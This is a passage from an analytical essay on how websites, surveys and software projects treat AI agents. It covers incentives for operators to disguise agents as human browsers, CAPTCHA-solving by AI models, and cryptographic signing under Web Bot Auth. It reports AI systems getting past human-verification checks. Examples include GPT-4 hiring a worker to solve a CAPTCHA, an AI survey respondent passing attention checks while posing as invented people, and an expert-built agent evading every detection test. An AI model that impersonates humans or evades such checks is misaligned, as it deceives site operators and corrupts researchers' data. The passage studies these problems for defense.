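The cleanest figure for the model comes from a full browser, because the software is the same in both cases. Of the 1,028 sites that served a person's browser, 19.3 percent refused the same browser when it declared itself to be ChatGPT-User, so a_H is 1 by construction and a_D is 0.807. If V is 1, so that the loss is measured in successful visits, and one disguised visit in ten is caught, the gain from lying is 0.193 and the expected loss is 0.1 × L. To deter the operator, L must therefore exceed 1.93, almost twice the value of a successful visit.

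The table below repeats the calculation for other agents. The catch rates are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often sites catch disguised agents.

| Declared identity | Access lost by declaring | Loss needed if q = 0.1 | Loss needed if q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot, full browser | 24.8% | 2.48 | 24.8 |
| ChatGPT-User, full browser | 19.3% | 1.93 | 19.3 |
| Perplexity-User, full browser | 16.6% | 1.66 | 16.6 |
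| On-demand fetchers, less popular sites | 7.8–10.9% | 0.78–1.09 | 7.8–10.9 |
| Unknown bot, popular sites | 5.7% | 0.57 | 5.7 |

These losses are small if V is the value of looking up one web page. An operator would lose far more from a closed shopping account or a lawsuit than the value of two page visits, so even a catch rate well below 1 percent could deter one that expected such a penalty. But most sites impose no penalty beyond refusing the disguised agents they detect, so L is close to zero and the operator gains by lying at any catch rate.

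An operator can also declare its agent everywhere and disguise it only where a site refuses. Deterring this takes a larger penalty, because the operator gains more from each lie. Disguising the full browser this way would eliminate every refusal in the sample, so with q at 0.1 the loss would have to exceed 10 successful visits rather than 1.93. For the simpler client, whose spoofing dividend was 61 to 69 percent, it would have to exceed 6.1 to 6.9. But a disguise may be easier to catch just after a refusal, because the same agent has recently visited under its own name. Cloudflare tested Perplexity for this pattern in 2025.

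Chen and colleagues suggest that the spoofing dividend was the incentive for the name change Cloudflare reported in that test. Their measurements show that a company in Perplexity's position could gain access by using a browser's name, but they can't show why any particular request used one. Perplexity disputes most of Cloudflare's account.

A site can narrow the gap between a_H and a_D by catching more disguised agents on entry or by admitting more declared ones. It can also reduce penalties for operators that report themselves. Admitting more declared agents is the only one of these measures that works without detection, but it requires the site to give up part of the rule it wanted to enforce.

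### Labels that cost nothing to change

Computer scientists have studied a more general form of this problem, called strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people based on their observable traits. Contestant sees the rule and may change those traits at a cost. Contestant scores 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, so it makes a change only if the change turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than 2. Jury wants its decisions to match what was true before the change.

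Their example is school admissions. The number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school, but if schools used it to select students, parents could fill an attic with unread books. A school that anticipates this can raise its cutoff. Suppose it wants children from homes with at least 100 books, and parents will buy up to 50 more to secure a place. A cutoff of 100 would admit children from homes that started with as few as 50. A cutoff of 150 would admit only children from homes that started with at least 100, although some of their parents would have to buy books to qualify.

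This remedy depends on the cost of faking. Hardt and colleagues prove that Jury can efficiently find a near-optimal rule for a broad class of cost functions. For cost functions in general, finding even an approximately optimal rule is computationally intractable under standard assumptions. But an agent can change its User-Agent string at no cost, so a rule based on that string gives Jury no cutoff to raise. If every agent responded as Contestant does, those with AI names would change them, and a rule that refused AI names would not keep any agent out.

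The User-Agent rule still has an effect because many operators don't respond that way. Some value honesty, and others expect a penalty. For the latter, the expected penalty qL takes the place of Contestant's cost. Parents pay for the books whether or not the school finds out, whereas a disguised agent is penalized only if it is caught. A site that relies on declared names therefore needs some other way of detecting agents that misreport.

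Access rules are harder to evade when they rely on traits that an agent can't change without defeating its own purpose. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network, where a spammer who removed the link to a malicious site would have no reason to send the message. A training crawler has to collect many pages, so it can't easily evade limits on volume. These limits work less well against a shopping agent, which may need no more pages than a person does.

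Some companies keep the details of their filters secret. Hardt and colleagues warn that secrecy is not a robust solution, because information can leak and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. By changing one signal at a time, for example, Chen and colleagues inferred how sites behind Cloudflare and Akamai treat different names without seeing either company's rules.

### Claims that only some actors can make

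A name is more useful when some visitors can't claim it. In *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, Green and Laffont (1986) analyzed situations in which what a person can say depends on what is true of them. For example, anybody can claim to be a doctor, but only some people can produce a medical license.

Economists often analyze rules using the revelation principle. It holds that if a rule achieves some result while people misreport, another rule can achieve the same result while everyone tells the truth. The second rule gives each honest person what they would have got by lying under the first. Green and Laffont worked out when the principle still holds if some lies are impossible.

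A website can easily be in a situation where it gets exactly the visitors it wants only if one of them lies. Suppose a site wants to admit people and a small company's shopping agent but keep out a bulk scraper. The scraper can copy the shopping agent's name, but it can't pass as a person because running full browsers at its volume would cost too much. The shopping agent can pass as a person. If the site admits visitors who give the shopping agent's name, the scraper will use that name to get in. If the site admits only visitors who look human, the scraper stays out, but the shopping agent has to pose as a person to get in.

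A site in this position may have little reason to catch the shopping agent, even though its filter gives the agent a reason to lie. Verification removes this conflict because, if the scraper can't copy the agent's name, the site can admit the agent under that name and still refuse the scraper.

Verification can confirm that a request comes from a named agent, but it can't rule out that an unverified request does too. An operator therefore provides proof only when doing so helps it.

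### When silence gives an actor away

Under some conditions, withholding proof is useless because others can infer the truth from the silence. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) describes a seller who knows several facts about a product. The seller can report or conceal each fact but can't misreport it, perhaps because the buyer can check. The buyer can tell when the seller is concealing something. Milgrom proves that the buyer will treat anything concealed as unfavorable, and that the seller's best response is to disclose everything relevant.

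Economists call the process unraveling. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, credit the result to Grossman as well as Milgrom. If three sellers have products worth $9, $6 and $3, and none of them reveals this, buyers will pay the average, $6. The best seller gains by proving that its product is worth $9. The average of the other two is then $4.50, so the middle seller gains by proving its product's value too. Only the worst seller stays silent, so buyers can infer that its product is worth $3.

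The same process could in theory expose AI agents. If every person could prove they were human without any burden, and no agent could fake the proof, people would offer it wherever a site favored humans. The site could then conclude that any visitor who offered no proof was an agent, so an agent would gain nothing by staying silent.

Neither of Milgrom's main assumptions holds on the web today. An agent can misreport by sending a browser's name, and the site often can't tell that a visitor has withheld information. People don't normally prove that they are human before they read a page, so a visitor who offers no proof looks like nearly all of a site's human customers. A site that treated a lack of proof as evidence of AI would have to turn those customers away too.

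Disclosure rules for agents also put the burden on the wrong party. Unraveling starts when actors with favorable information disclose it to distinguish themselves. On a site that prefers humans, those actors are the humans, but the rules require disclosure from agents, who lose by identifying themselves. Unraveling can't start unless humans can prove they are human or agents are penalized for failing to disclose.

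Even if proof of being human were widely available, unraveling could stop partway. Dranove and Jin explain that when disclosure has a cost, only sellers above some threshold of quality disclose. Website visitors might have to spend time or give up privacy to prove they are human, and many would not do that to read one article. Others would have no suitable credential. Agents could then hide among the people who offered no proof.

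Dranove and Jin report that restaurants usually did not post their hygiene reports until the law required it, even though the cleanest ones would seem to benefit from doing so. Customers may not have noticed that the reports were missing, or may not have assumed that a missing report meant a bad one.

Unraveling is more likely among visitors that a site already knows are automated. If most reputable operators proved their agents' names, a request from a data center without such proof would look suspicious, and the site could refuse it without turning away many people. But operators will supply the proof only where it improves their access. If a site uses verified names to exclude agents, a reputable operator's agent is better off staying anonymous.

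### What a label costs in software projects

Creators have the same incentive to misreport when online platforms ask them to label AI-generated content. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) presents a model in which viewers value content less when it has an AI label and penalize creators further if the platform exposes them for leaving the label off. The platform detects only some unlabeled content, so some creators gain by taking the risk. In this model, requiring labels is the best policy only when AI content is valuable but not dominant and AI saves creators a substantial but not overwhelming amount. If AI content is poor, the requirement mainly discourages people from using AI without improving what viewers see. If it is very good, viewers' distrust of the label and the cost of enforcement discourage worthwhile work.

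Contributors to software projects propose changes as pull requests, which the project can merge or reject. Merge rates can therefore help measure how much being labelled an AI agent lowers a contributor's chance of acceptance. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests from AI agents and from people in five repositories during the first half of 2025. Projects merged 80 percent of the pull requests from people and 41 percent of those from agents. If the label caused the whole difference, a_H − a_D would be 0.39, about twice the gap that ChatGPT-User's name caused on popular websites.

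Much of the difference has another cause. Many of the human authors could merge their own work, and they often did so without anyone else's approval. Projects merged 61 percent of the human pull requests that nobody else had approved, compared with 12 percent of the agents'. In 88 percent of those human merges, the author did the merging. Once another person had approved a change, projects merged 95 percent of the agents' work and 96 percent of the humans'. If we count only merges by someone other than the author, agents did slightly better, at 39 percent against 35. An agent that posed as a human newcomer would not gain the right to merge its own code, so hiding could not close the 39-point difference.

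A gap remains at the approval stage, where other people approved 53 percent of human pull requests but only 35 percent of agents'. The label may have contributed, but the code was different too. In a separate test of 30 merged agent changes meant to improve performance, Qi and colleagues found that nine gave no significant gain or made the software slower. Reviewing AI code can also take more work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

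*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports a much smaller gap for Claude Code. Projects accepted 83.8 percent of 567 pull requests made with it, compared with 91.0 percent of human ones. This comparison has the same weakness, because the two groups differed in more than their labels. The model requires an estimate of how the same code would fare with and without the label.

Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, had 447 software engineers at Microsoft review the same four pieces of code, and randomly varied whether the description said that the author had used AI. This label had no detectable effect on how the engineers rated the code or its author. A label saying that the author was senior raised both ratings, so the engineers were taking more than the code into account.

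These engineers were unusually comfortable with AI, since 97.8 percent of them used it to write code. Butler and colleagues compare their result with an earlier study at a Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9 percent less competent. That penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who did not use AI themselves. Together, the results suggest that the penalty for an AI label depends heavily on the reviewer and may shrink as reviewers start using AI.

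The Microsoft experiment has limits. The researchers did not check whether each engineer had noticed the label, and anyone who missed it would have made the effect look smaller. The label also said that a person had used AI as a tool, which may worry a reviewer less than code submitted by an agent acting alone. Finally, the engineers gave their ratings in a survey, with no project at stake.

Even where disclosing AI use may carry little penalty, few contributors do it. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) searched the public records of 19 projects for statements that a contributor had used AI. In 2026, 0.43 percent of pull requests had such a statement in the median quantum computing project, and 4.56 percent did in the median mainstream scientific project. Actual use must be at least this high and is probably much higher. Contributors could be staying silent because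 they fear rejection, or because no one asked them to disclose. All eight mainstream projects ask contributors to disclose AI use, but only three of the eleven quantum projects do.

Projects also disagree about whether contributors should label their use of AI. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) found that 48.8 percent of the AI policies it examined require disclosure. The maintainers of Requests, a popular Python library, tell contributors to remove any line that credits an AI as co-author and to take full responsibility for the code. Another project promises no penalty for using AI but rejects pull requests if it suspects that the contributor has hidden it. In the model, this policy brings a_D close to a_H and adds a loss for lying, so a contributor who trusts the promise has little reason to hide AI use. But because the project acts on suspicion, it may also reject contributors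 who didn't use AI.

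## Testing whether a visitor is human

A site that doesn't trust its visitors' declarations can test them. These tests measure an ability, such as reading distorted letters, or a pattern of behavior, such as how a pointer moves across the page, and the site infers from the result whether the visitor is human. The inference is reliable only while nearly all people pass and machines fail. Machines keep improving, so sites have had to keep replacing their tests.

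Passing the test shows, at most, that a human took part at that moment. If Ana's shopping agent stops at a puzzle and she solves it, the shop is right to conclude that a person is present, but the agent may do everything that follows.

### A series of failed inferences

The best-known tests are CAPTCHAs, short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart." *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces the name to a 2003 paper by von Ahn and colleagues. Early CAPTCHAs showed distorted text that people could read but software of the time generally couldn't. Mori and Malik published a way to break one visual CAPTCHA in 2003, and neural networks later read such text more accurately than people do.

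Sites next asked visitors to pick out objects in photographs, on the assumption that machines couldn't recognize things in varied scenes. By 2016, researchers had broken these puzzles too. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) cites an early solver that got 70 percent of Google's image puzzles right. Companies such as Arkose Labs then introduced puzzles that needed some reasoning, such as rotating an object or matching icons. These worked until AI models could both process images and follow written instructions. When Liu and colleagues tested models from late 2025, the leading ones solved a simple animal-selection puzzle every time and a harder puzzle, called Bingo, 80 to 90 percent of the time.

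In each case, designers took a temporary weakness of machines for a lasting difference between machines and people.

Operators also defeated CAPTCHAs by paying workers to solve them. A human does solve the puzzle, as the test requires, but that human isn't the visitor. In a 2023 safety test, GPT-4 turned to a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA. Ousat and colleagues looked at seven solving services, which charge between $0.10 and $5 per 1,000 puzzles and rely on human workers, software or both. One estimate they cite puts the market at $4.8 million to $128.1 million a year, so its size is very uncertain.

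At those prices, passing a puzzle costs at most half a cent, so the puzzle acts as a small entry charge, whoever the visitor is. The charge may deter a spammer who earns less than that per message, but it won't deter the operator of an agent about to place a $200 order.

Many sites now use tests that visitors never see. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 scores each session between 0 and 1, based on the visitor's behavior and browser, and by default a site accepts visitors who score at least 0.5. Ousat and colleagues inspected about 350,000 landing pages of popular sites and found one of four major testing services on 35,786 of them. On 67 percent of those, the service was reCAPTCHA v3. The real number of sites using such tests must be higher, because sites usually put them on login and checkout pages. Sites switched from puzzles to scoring largely because puzzles drive customers away. Paid services for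 getting past these tests also succeed less often against scoring than against puzzles, with an average success rate of only 23 percent against scoring.

A score is based on the inference that a visitor is probably human if its browser and behavior look like an ordinary user's. Ousat and colleagues consider this inherently weak because the signals have to be ones that ordinary people produce without effort, so others can obtain them too. Agents also behave differently from one another. Wang and colleagues saw agents' pointers jump straight to their targets, but Kang and colleagues recorded agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI moving the pointer from one click to the next and typing one character at a time, so a site that looked only for jumping pointers would miss them. Agents don't always do less than people, either; in Wang and colleagues' study, ChatGPT's agent scrolled farther and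 for longer, on average, than the students did.

### How well agents solve current puzzles

*HLL* (Song, Su et al., 2026) tested eight AI models on ten kinds of CAPTCHA in a simulated web environment. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90 percent of the puzzles on uncluttered pages. Distorted text was nearly useless as a test, since each of the five leading models read at least 97 percent of it correctly. Clicking icons in a set order was much harder, and no model succeeded more than 56 percent of the time. Opus 4.6's success rate fell to 79 percent when distracting content surrounded the puzzles, and to 62 percent on harder versions of five puzzle types.

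The researchers then counted a correct answer only if the recorded clicks and drags were consistent with solving the puzzle. On the eight puzzle types that allowed this check, Opus 4.6's success rate fell from 88 percent to 24 percent, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 45 percent. These models were much better at finding the answer than at producing it in an acceptable way, which supports the move from setting puzzles to checking behavior. But 45 percent is a high pass rate for a security check. If attempts are independent, an agent with that success rate has about a 70 percent chance of passing within two tries. The checks were also simpler than commercial bot detection, which Song and colleagues did not try to reproduce.

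Liu and colleagues designed new puzzles around tasks that people do easily and current agents do badly, such as following a moving object or dragging a piece into place. People solved 98.8 percent of them, taking 31 seconds on average. The best model, GPT-5.2, solved 5.9 percent, and testing it cost more than $3,100. Giving a model more time to reason hardly helped. Gemini 3 Flash solved 0.6 percent with minimal reasoning and 3.2 percent with the most.

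Part of this gap comes from how the researchers chose the puzzles. They kept a type only if Gemini 3 Flash had failed it more than 70 percent of the time in a pilot and people had passed it more than 90 percent of the time. Five other models also did badly, so the puzzles don't just exploit the weaknesses of one model. But newer versions of all these models have since come out, and one of the tested models, Claude Opus 4.5, had already solved 60 percent of the puzzles in one jigsaw category. Text and image CAPTCHAs also started with a large gap between people and machines, which later narrowed.

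Tasks that are hard for AI models can also be hard for people. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether people and models can find images hidden inside other images, and proposes a CAPTCHA that would ask visitors to select, for example, every picture containing a hidden zebra. On one kind of image, people were right 69 percent of the time and a model 47 percent. On another kind, people were right 71 percent of the time and the best model 88 percent. Even a CAPTCHA that used the first kind would turn away nearly a third of human visitors on their first attempt.

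### AI respondents in paid surveys

Researchers who run online surveys pay respondents and want only humans to take part. An agent's answers, however accurate, are no use to a study of what people think. The incentive to misreport is strong, because an agent that declares itself earns nothing. However, *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* explains that the usual safeguards exist to catch people who are inattentive or have misunderstood. A typical check tells the respondent to pick a particular answer, an instruction that a distracted person may miss but a language model rarely will.

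Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent to test how well online surveys can detect AI. In each run, OpenAI's o4-mini answered in character as an invented person with a given age, education, income and home state, and the software kept track of its earlier answers. Westwood repeated each main experiment 300 times with new profiles. The respondent passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, the respondent typed 17 every time. Its apparent knowledge also varied with the profile's education. It named 95.5 percent of US state capitals when given a postgraduate's profile, compared with 30 percent when given the profile of someone who hadn't finished high school.

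Westwood concludes that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer came from a human. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing separate checks is much easier than joining a survey platform, building up a believable history and taking part repeatedly without anyone noticing. The better platforms follow each respondent's identity, devices and answers across many surveys. They also complain that Westwood withheld the code, so nobody can reproduce the result. *PNAS*, which had published Westwood's article, rejected the reply in May 2026. One of its authors works for the survey platform Prolific and another has advised it, so they have an interest in the question. Still, they are right about the experiment's scope. It showed that common checks don't stop a capable agent, but it couldn't show how many such agents are answering surveys. Publishing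 the code would have helped other researchers, but also given fraudsters a working tool.

In October 2026, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues published *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They put 12 tests of whether a respondent was human into a survey and gave it to AI agents, users of seven online platforms, and 211 people who took it in person, so that the researchers knew they were human. The in-person group failed some of the tests more than 16 percent of the time. Without this comparison, a researcher might have taken such failures as evidence of many AI agents. Other tests caught almost no agents.

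Five tests worked well, including an analysis of how respondents typed, questions that machines answer better than people do, and reCAPTCHA v3. Zhang and colleagues flagged anyone who failed at least one test, which included every commercial agent working from simple instructions and 2.4 percent of the verified humans. Across the platforms, the share of respondents flagged ranged from 6 percent on Prolific to 41 percent in a sample from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The Prolific rate did not differ significantly from the rate for verified humans.

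A flagged survey response may still come from a person who looked up an answer or pasted in text from a chatbot. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45 percent of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. These participants could all have been human, even if some of their answers weren't their own. The damage to the research may be similar whether a person or an agent submits such answers. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the Mechanical Turk sample rated using AI to complete surveys as much more ethical than the verified humans did, at 2.33 against 0.86. After the researchers removed the flagged responses, the ratings were 1.22 and 0.85, and the difference was no longer significant.

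The researchers also asked outside experts to build agents that could avoid detection. Six agents whose designers hadn't seen the survey were detected every time. A seventh designer knew all the tests and could practice on the survey. That designer's agent avoided detection every time, although the designer didn't attempt reCAPTCHA. The agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with about 8 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run for a payment of $1. Zhang and colleagues therefore doubt that many such agents are in use, and advise researchers to vary their tests so that nobody can prepare for them.

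The cost of running such an agent is a good defense against someone who wants the $1 payment, at least until that cost falls, but a weaker one against someone who wants to change the result. Westwood found that a user could instruct the AI respondent to push a poll in a chosen direction, and a campaign or a foreign government might be willing to lose $5 per response to do that.

### When most flagged visitors are human

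A detector that classifies nearly every visitor correctly can still be wrong about most of the visitors it flags if few visitors are agents. In a hypothetical example, a site gets a million visits, 5 percent of them from undeclared agents, and its detector catches 95 percent of the agents but wrongly flags 2 percent of the people. It flags 47,500 of the 50,000 agents and 19,000 of the 950,000 people, so 29 percent of the flagged visitors are human. If agents made only 1 percent of the visits, that share would rise to 68 percent with the same detector.

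| Agents' share of visits | Agents flagged | People flagged | Humans among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,500 | 19,800 | 68% |
| 5% | 47,500 | 19,000 | 29% |
| 50% | 475,000 | 10,000 | 2% |

In general, if agents make a share p of the visits, and the detector flags a share d of the agents and a share f of the people, the human share of those flagged is

f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + dp].

When agents make only a small share of visits, a low error rate isn't enough, because the detector has so many humans it could wrongly flag. To bring the human share of flagged visits below 5 percent on the site where agents make 1 percent of visits, the detector could wrongly flag only about one human visit in 2,000.

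The survey results show the same effect with real data. If every agent fails the five tests and people online fail them as often as people did in person, agents would make up about 4 percent of the Prolific sample, and nearly 40 percent of the flagged respondents there would be human. In the Mechanical Turk sample, agents would make up about 40 percent, and fewer than 4 percent of those flagged would be human. These figures are rough because the 2.4 percent error rate comes from just five people, but they suggest that discarding every flagged response makes more sense on Mechanical Turk than on Prolific.

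The harm from wrongly flagging a person as an agent depends on what the site does next. If the illustrative site where 5 percent of visitors are agents refuses everyone it flags, it turns away 19,000 people. If it instead gave everyone it flagged one of the new puzzles from Liu and colleagues, the 19,000 people would spend about 160 hours in total solving them and around 230 would still fail, but only about 2,800 of the 47,500 flagged agents would get in. Older puzzles that agents solve 90 percent of the time would mostly waste people's time, because nearly 43,000 agents would get in.

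### Who bears the errors

If a detector wrongly flags 2 percent of human visits, much of that error may fall on a small group of people who get flagged nearly every time, because detectors respond to traits that stay the same from one visit to the next. Someone who navigates by keyboard today will do so tomorrow, and on other sites with the same detector. If each visit instead carried an independent 2 percent risk, a person who made 100 visits would have an 87 percent chance of at least one wrong flag, but would get through without trouble 98 times on average.

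Disabled people are likely to be in that group. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that CAPTCHAs may disproportionately burden users with disabilities and suggest offering alternatives to visual puzzles. Some of their own puzzles require judging shadows or counting by color, which a blind person can't do, and others require dragging pieces, which is hard for someone with a tremor. A spoken version would help many blind users, but speech recognition software has already solved audio CAPTCHAs, so a site that offers one may lose most of its protection against bots.

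Scoring removes the puzzle, but people who behave unusually can still get a low score. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their students were a narrow sample, so their near-perfect results don't show how the detector would treat an 80-year-old or someone using a screen reader. A person with a low score may see only a page that doesn't work, without being able to tell what went wrong or ask for another test, as they could after failing a puzzle.

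Some disabled people will also want an agent because a site is hard for them to use. A more accurate test would make access harder for them because it would detect their agents more reliably. Personhood credentials would prove that a visitor is a person without measuring any ability. They would spare people the puzzles but wouldn't help a user whose agent does the browsing.

### Blocking agents by accident

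Human-verification tests can also stop agents that a site wants, as happened to Muse at Walmart. ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), an AI-generated summary of an October TechCrunch article, lists human-verification prompts among the obstacles there.

The checks correctly identified the visitor as software, but shops use them to stop scrapers and fraud, treating being human as a sign of being harmless. That was reasonable when hardly any automated visitors came to buy something. Now the 47,500 agents that the illustrative site correctly flags could include many that are shopping for its customers. Better detection wouldn't help, because even a perfect test of whether a visitor is human would stop all of them. Loosening the test would also let in scrapers.

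On October 21, Walmart announced the Walmart Agent Gateway, a separate way for AI agents to shop, which will start as a trial for companies and developers. EconoTimes' *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls* (2026) reports that Walmart says its ordinary site can be slow and error-prone for automated programs. The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026) reports that customers will be able to approve each purchase or let an agent buy on its own up to a spending limit, and that Walmart will keep agents' purchases apart from personal orders. An agent that uses the gateway has no reason to pass as a person, but agents that keep using the ordinary site will presumably still face its checks.

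## Proving that a request comes from a named agent

Even an agent with no reason to hide, such as one that shops through Walmart's gateway, may need to show that it is not an impostor using a well-known name. It can help to have an attestation, a cryptographic statement in which someone vouches for a fact about a client, such as which operator runs it. The most developed scheme for agents is Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare proposed in May 2025 and the IETF is now working on. Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google set out the latest draft, dated September 1, in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026).

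### How an agent signs a request

The operator first makes a private key for creating signatures and a public key for checking them. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one, so the operator can safely publish the public key. It does so in a directory, a small file at a fixed location on its own domain. Sites fetch the file over an encrypted connection, so they know it came from that domain.

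Suppose the operator of shopping-agent.example has done this, and Ana asks the agent to find her a lamp. Before the agent requests a page from the shop, its software signs chosen parts of the request with the private key and adds three headers.

| Header | What it contains | In Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | Where to find the public key | https://shopping-agent.example |
| Signature-Input | What the signature covers, which key made it, and when it starts and expires | The shop's domain and the Signature-Agent entry, valid from 10:00 to 10:01 |
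| Signature | The signature itself | A string of characters |

The signature must cover the site's domain or the page's full address, so a signature made for one site fails at another. It must also cover the Signature-Agent entry, which stops anyone from putting a different operator's name on a signed request.

When the request arrives, the shop (or an intermediary such as Cloudflare) reads the Signature-Agent header and fetches the operator's directory. It finds the key that Signature-Input refers to, then checks the signature and the expiry time. It can keep a copy of the directory so that it usually doesn't have to fetch it again for later requests. Meunier and Major advise sites to distinguish three results: verified, invalid and unverified. An offline directory, for example, makes a request unverified but isn't evidence against the agent.

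The site records the directory's address as the agent's identity, so an operator can replace its key without losing its reputation. The operator publishes the new key next to the old one for a while, then removes the old one.

The time limit exists because someone who gets hold of a signed request could send it again. If the signature covers only the shop's domain, the copied signature works for any page on that domain until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend a limit of at most 24 hours. According to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), Cloudflare suggests about a minute because it doesn't check whether a signature has already been used. An agent can also limit the signature to a single page. The signature covers the body of the request, which usually contains the details of an order, only if the agent adds a digest of the body (a short value computed from it) and signs that too.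 The draft leaves this optional, but a shop that takes orders from agents would be wise to ask for it.

### Compared with checking addresses

The older way to verify a crawler is to check its network address against the operator's published list. A related method, reverse DNS, looks up which domain an address belongs to. Neither method requires the operator to change its software or protect a key.

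Address lists work best for a company that controls its own addresses. Many operators rent machines from a cloud provider that also rents to others. Cloudflare points out that several services, or even several companies, can share one address, and that addresses change when the machines behind them change. An operator could buy its own block of addresses, but Meunier and Major describe this as expensive and slow, and the block may come with a bad reputation from a previous owner. A signature stays the same wherever the agent runs. An operator can also give its training crawler and its shopping agent separate keys and directories, so a site can admit one and refuse the other even if they share an address.

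Signing also lets an agent send Chrome's name for compatibility and still identify itself, because its own name goes in the Signature-Agent header. If an operator could sign its requests but chose not to, it couldn't give compatibility as the reason for not identifying its agent.

In principle, signatures could also identify agents that run in the user's own browser, such as Comet and Claude for Chrome, which send requests from home IP addresses that no operator can list. The difficulty is where to keep the private key. If every copy of a browser extension contained the same key, anyone who installed it could try to extract the key and sign their own requests. The operator could give each copy its own key, but then sites could use the key to track a person across the web. The operator's servers could instead sign each request for the browser, but then the operator would learn every page the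 agent visits. Signing is much simpler for cloud agents, because the operator already controls the machine that sends the request.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone who holds a key published at a given address signed the covered parts of the request. It doesn't prove that they sent it, because someone else may have sent a copy before the signature expired. It also doesn't prove that the domain belongs to a known company. A scraper can register a domain with an official-sounding name, publish a key there, and sign every request correctly, so the shop has to already know that shopping-agent.example is the agent Ana uses.

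The signature isn't evidence of good behavior either. At a working group meeting in Montreal in November 2025, Alissa Cooper asked whether sites really cared about a bot's identity or were using it as a stand-in for conduct, according to minutes from the IETF (2025). Cooper thought identity was a poor stand-in. Cloudflare has similarly said that "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans." Still, a stable identity lets a site connect today's request with last week's abuse, which it can't do if anyone can copy the agent's name.

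A valid signature does not show that the user consented to the request. If an attacker hijacks Ana's agent, the agent's software will keep signing requests, and each signature will be valid. Meunier and Major leave delegation out of the protocol and give an example where it might seem to be present. Alice's agent signs a request and passes it to a remote browser, which adds its own signature covering the agent's. The site can then verify that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorized the browser to act for it. A shop that wants to know whom an agent represents needs something more, such as the delegation tokens of Jones and colleagues.

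The site also can't tell which model is running, because an operator can replace one model with another and keep the same key. A signature doesn't even show that an AI is involved, since the IETF working group's charter page, *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, also lists web archivers and link checkers among the intended users. A site with a rule about AI agents therefore has to look up what each operator's software does and classify it.

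### What a missing signature proves

A signature can prove that a request comes from a named agent. The main limitation for a site that wants to keep agents out is that an unsigned request could come from a person, an honest agent whose operator hasn't adopted the scheme, or an agent in disguise. The working group's charter explicitly excludes techniques for telling bots that don't take part from visitors that aren't bots. Meunier and Major write that the protocol "targets honest clients that want to be recognised across requests." An operator with a bad reputation can also drop its old address and start again under a new one.

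A site learns a little about a visitor from a missing signature, although Meunier and Major say it learns nothing. In the last section's illustrative site, agents make 50,000 of a million visits. If half of those agent visits become signed, 975,000 unsigned visits remain, 25,000 of them from agents. Agents then account for 2.6 percent of unsigned visits, compared with 5 percent of all visits, so an unsigned visitor is slightly more likely to be human than a visitor overall. But the agents that remain unsigned include those with the most to hide, and a site that refused all unsigned visits would also refuse all 950,000 visits from people.

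The protocol lets a site refuse an unsigned request and ask for a signature. This is useful for an agent that can sign but didn't the first time. But a person's ordinary browser has no key to sign with, and a disguised agent can act like that browser.

If an operator signs every request its agent makes, a site can treat an unsigned request under that agent's name as an imitation. This check would catch impostors like those DataDome counted, unless they switched to a browser's name. Not all operators sign every request, so the check won't work for every agent.

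### Who signs and who checks

Several large companies already use the scheme. Rijo reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests. Google calls its implementation experimental and signs only some of the requests from its Google-Agent, so a site can't assume that an unsigned request under that name is fake. It advises sites to keep checking IP addresses and reverse DNS by default and to use signatures as a supplement.

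Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a cloud service on which other companies run agents, signs its browser traffic with one key for the whole service, though Amazon plans to introduce keys for individual customers. Until then, a site that blocks the key because one customer's agent misbehaves will also block every other customer's agent. Rijo describes a new hashed user ID that addresses a similar problem by letting a site act against one account behind a shared agent.

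Payment companies have also adopted the approach. Cloudflare worked with Visa and Mastercard on the Trusted Agent Protocol and Agent Pay, which use the same foundation as Web Bot Auth. Agents that make purchases have a particularly good reason to sign their requests, because a shop will want to know who is responsible before it accepts a card.

Cloudflare checks signatures for the sites on its network. In August 2025, it created a category called signed agents. According to Lee, an agent qualified if an end user generally directed it, if the platform it ran on signed its requests, and if it complied with Cloudflare's policy. The category separated user-directed agents from crawlers that work for a single company. Since July 1, 2026, Cloudflare has counted signed agents among its verified bots.

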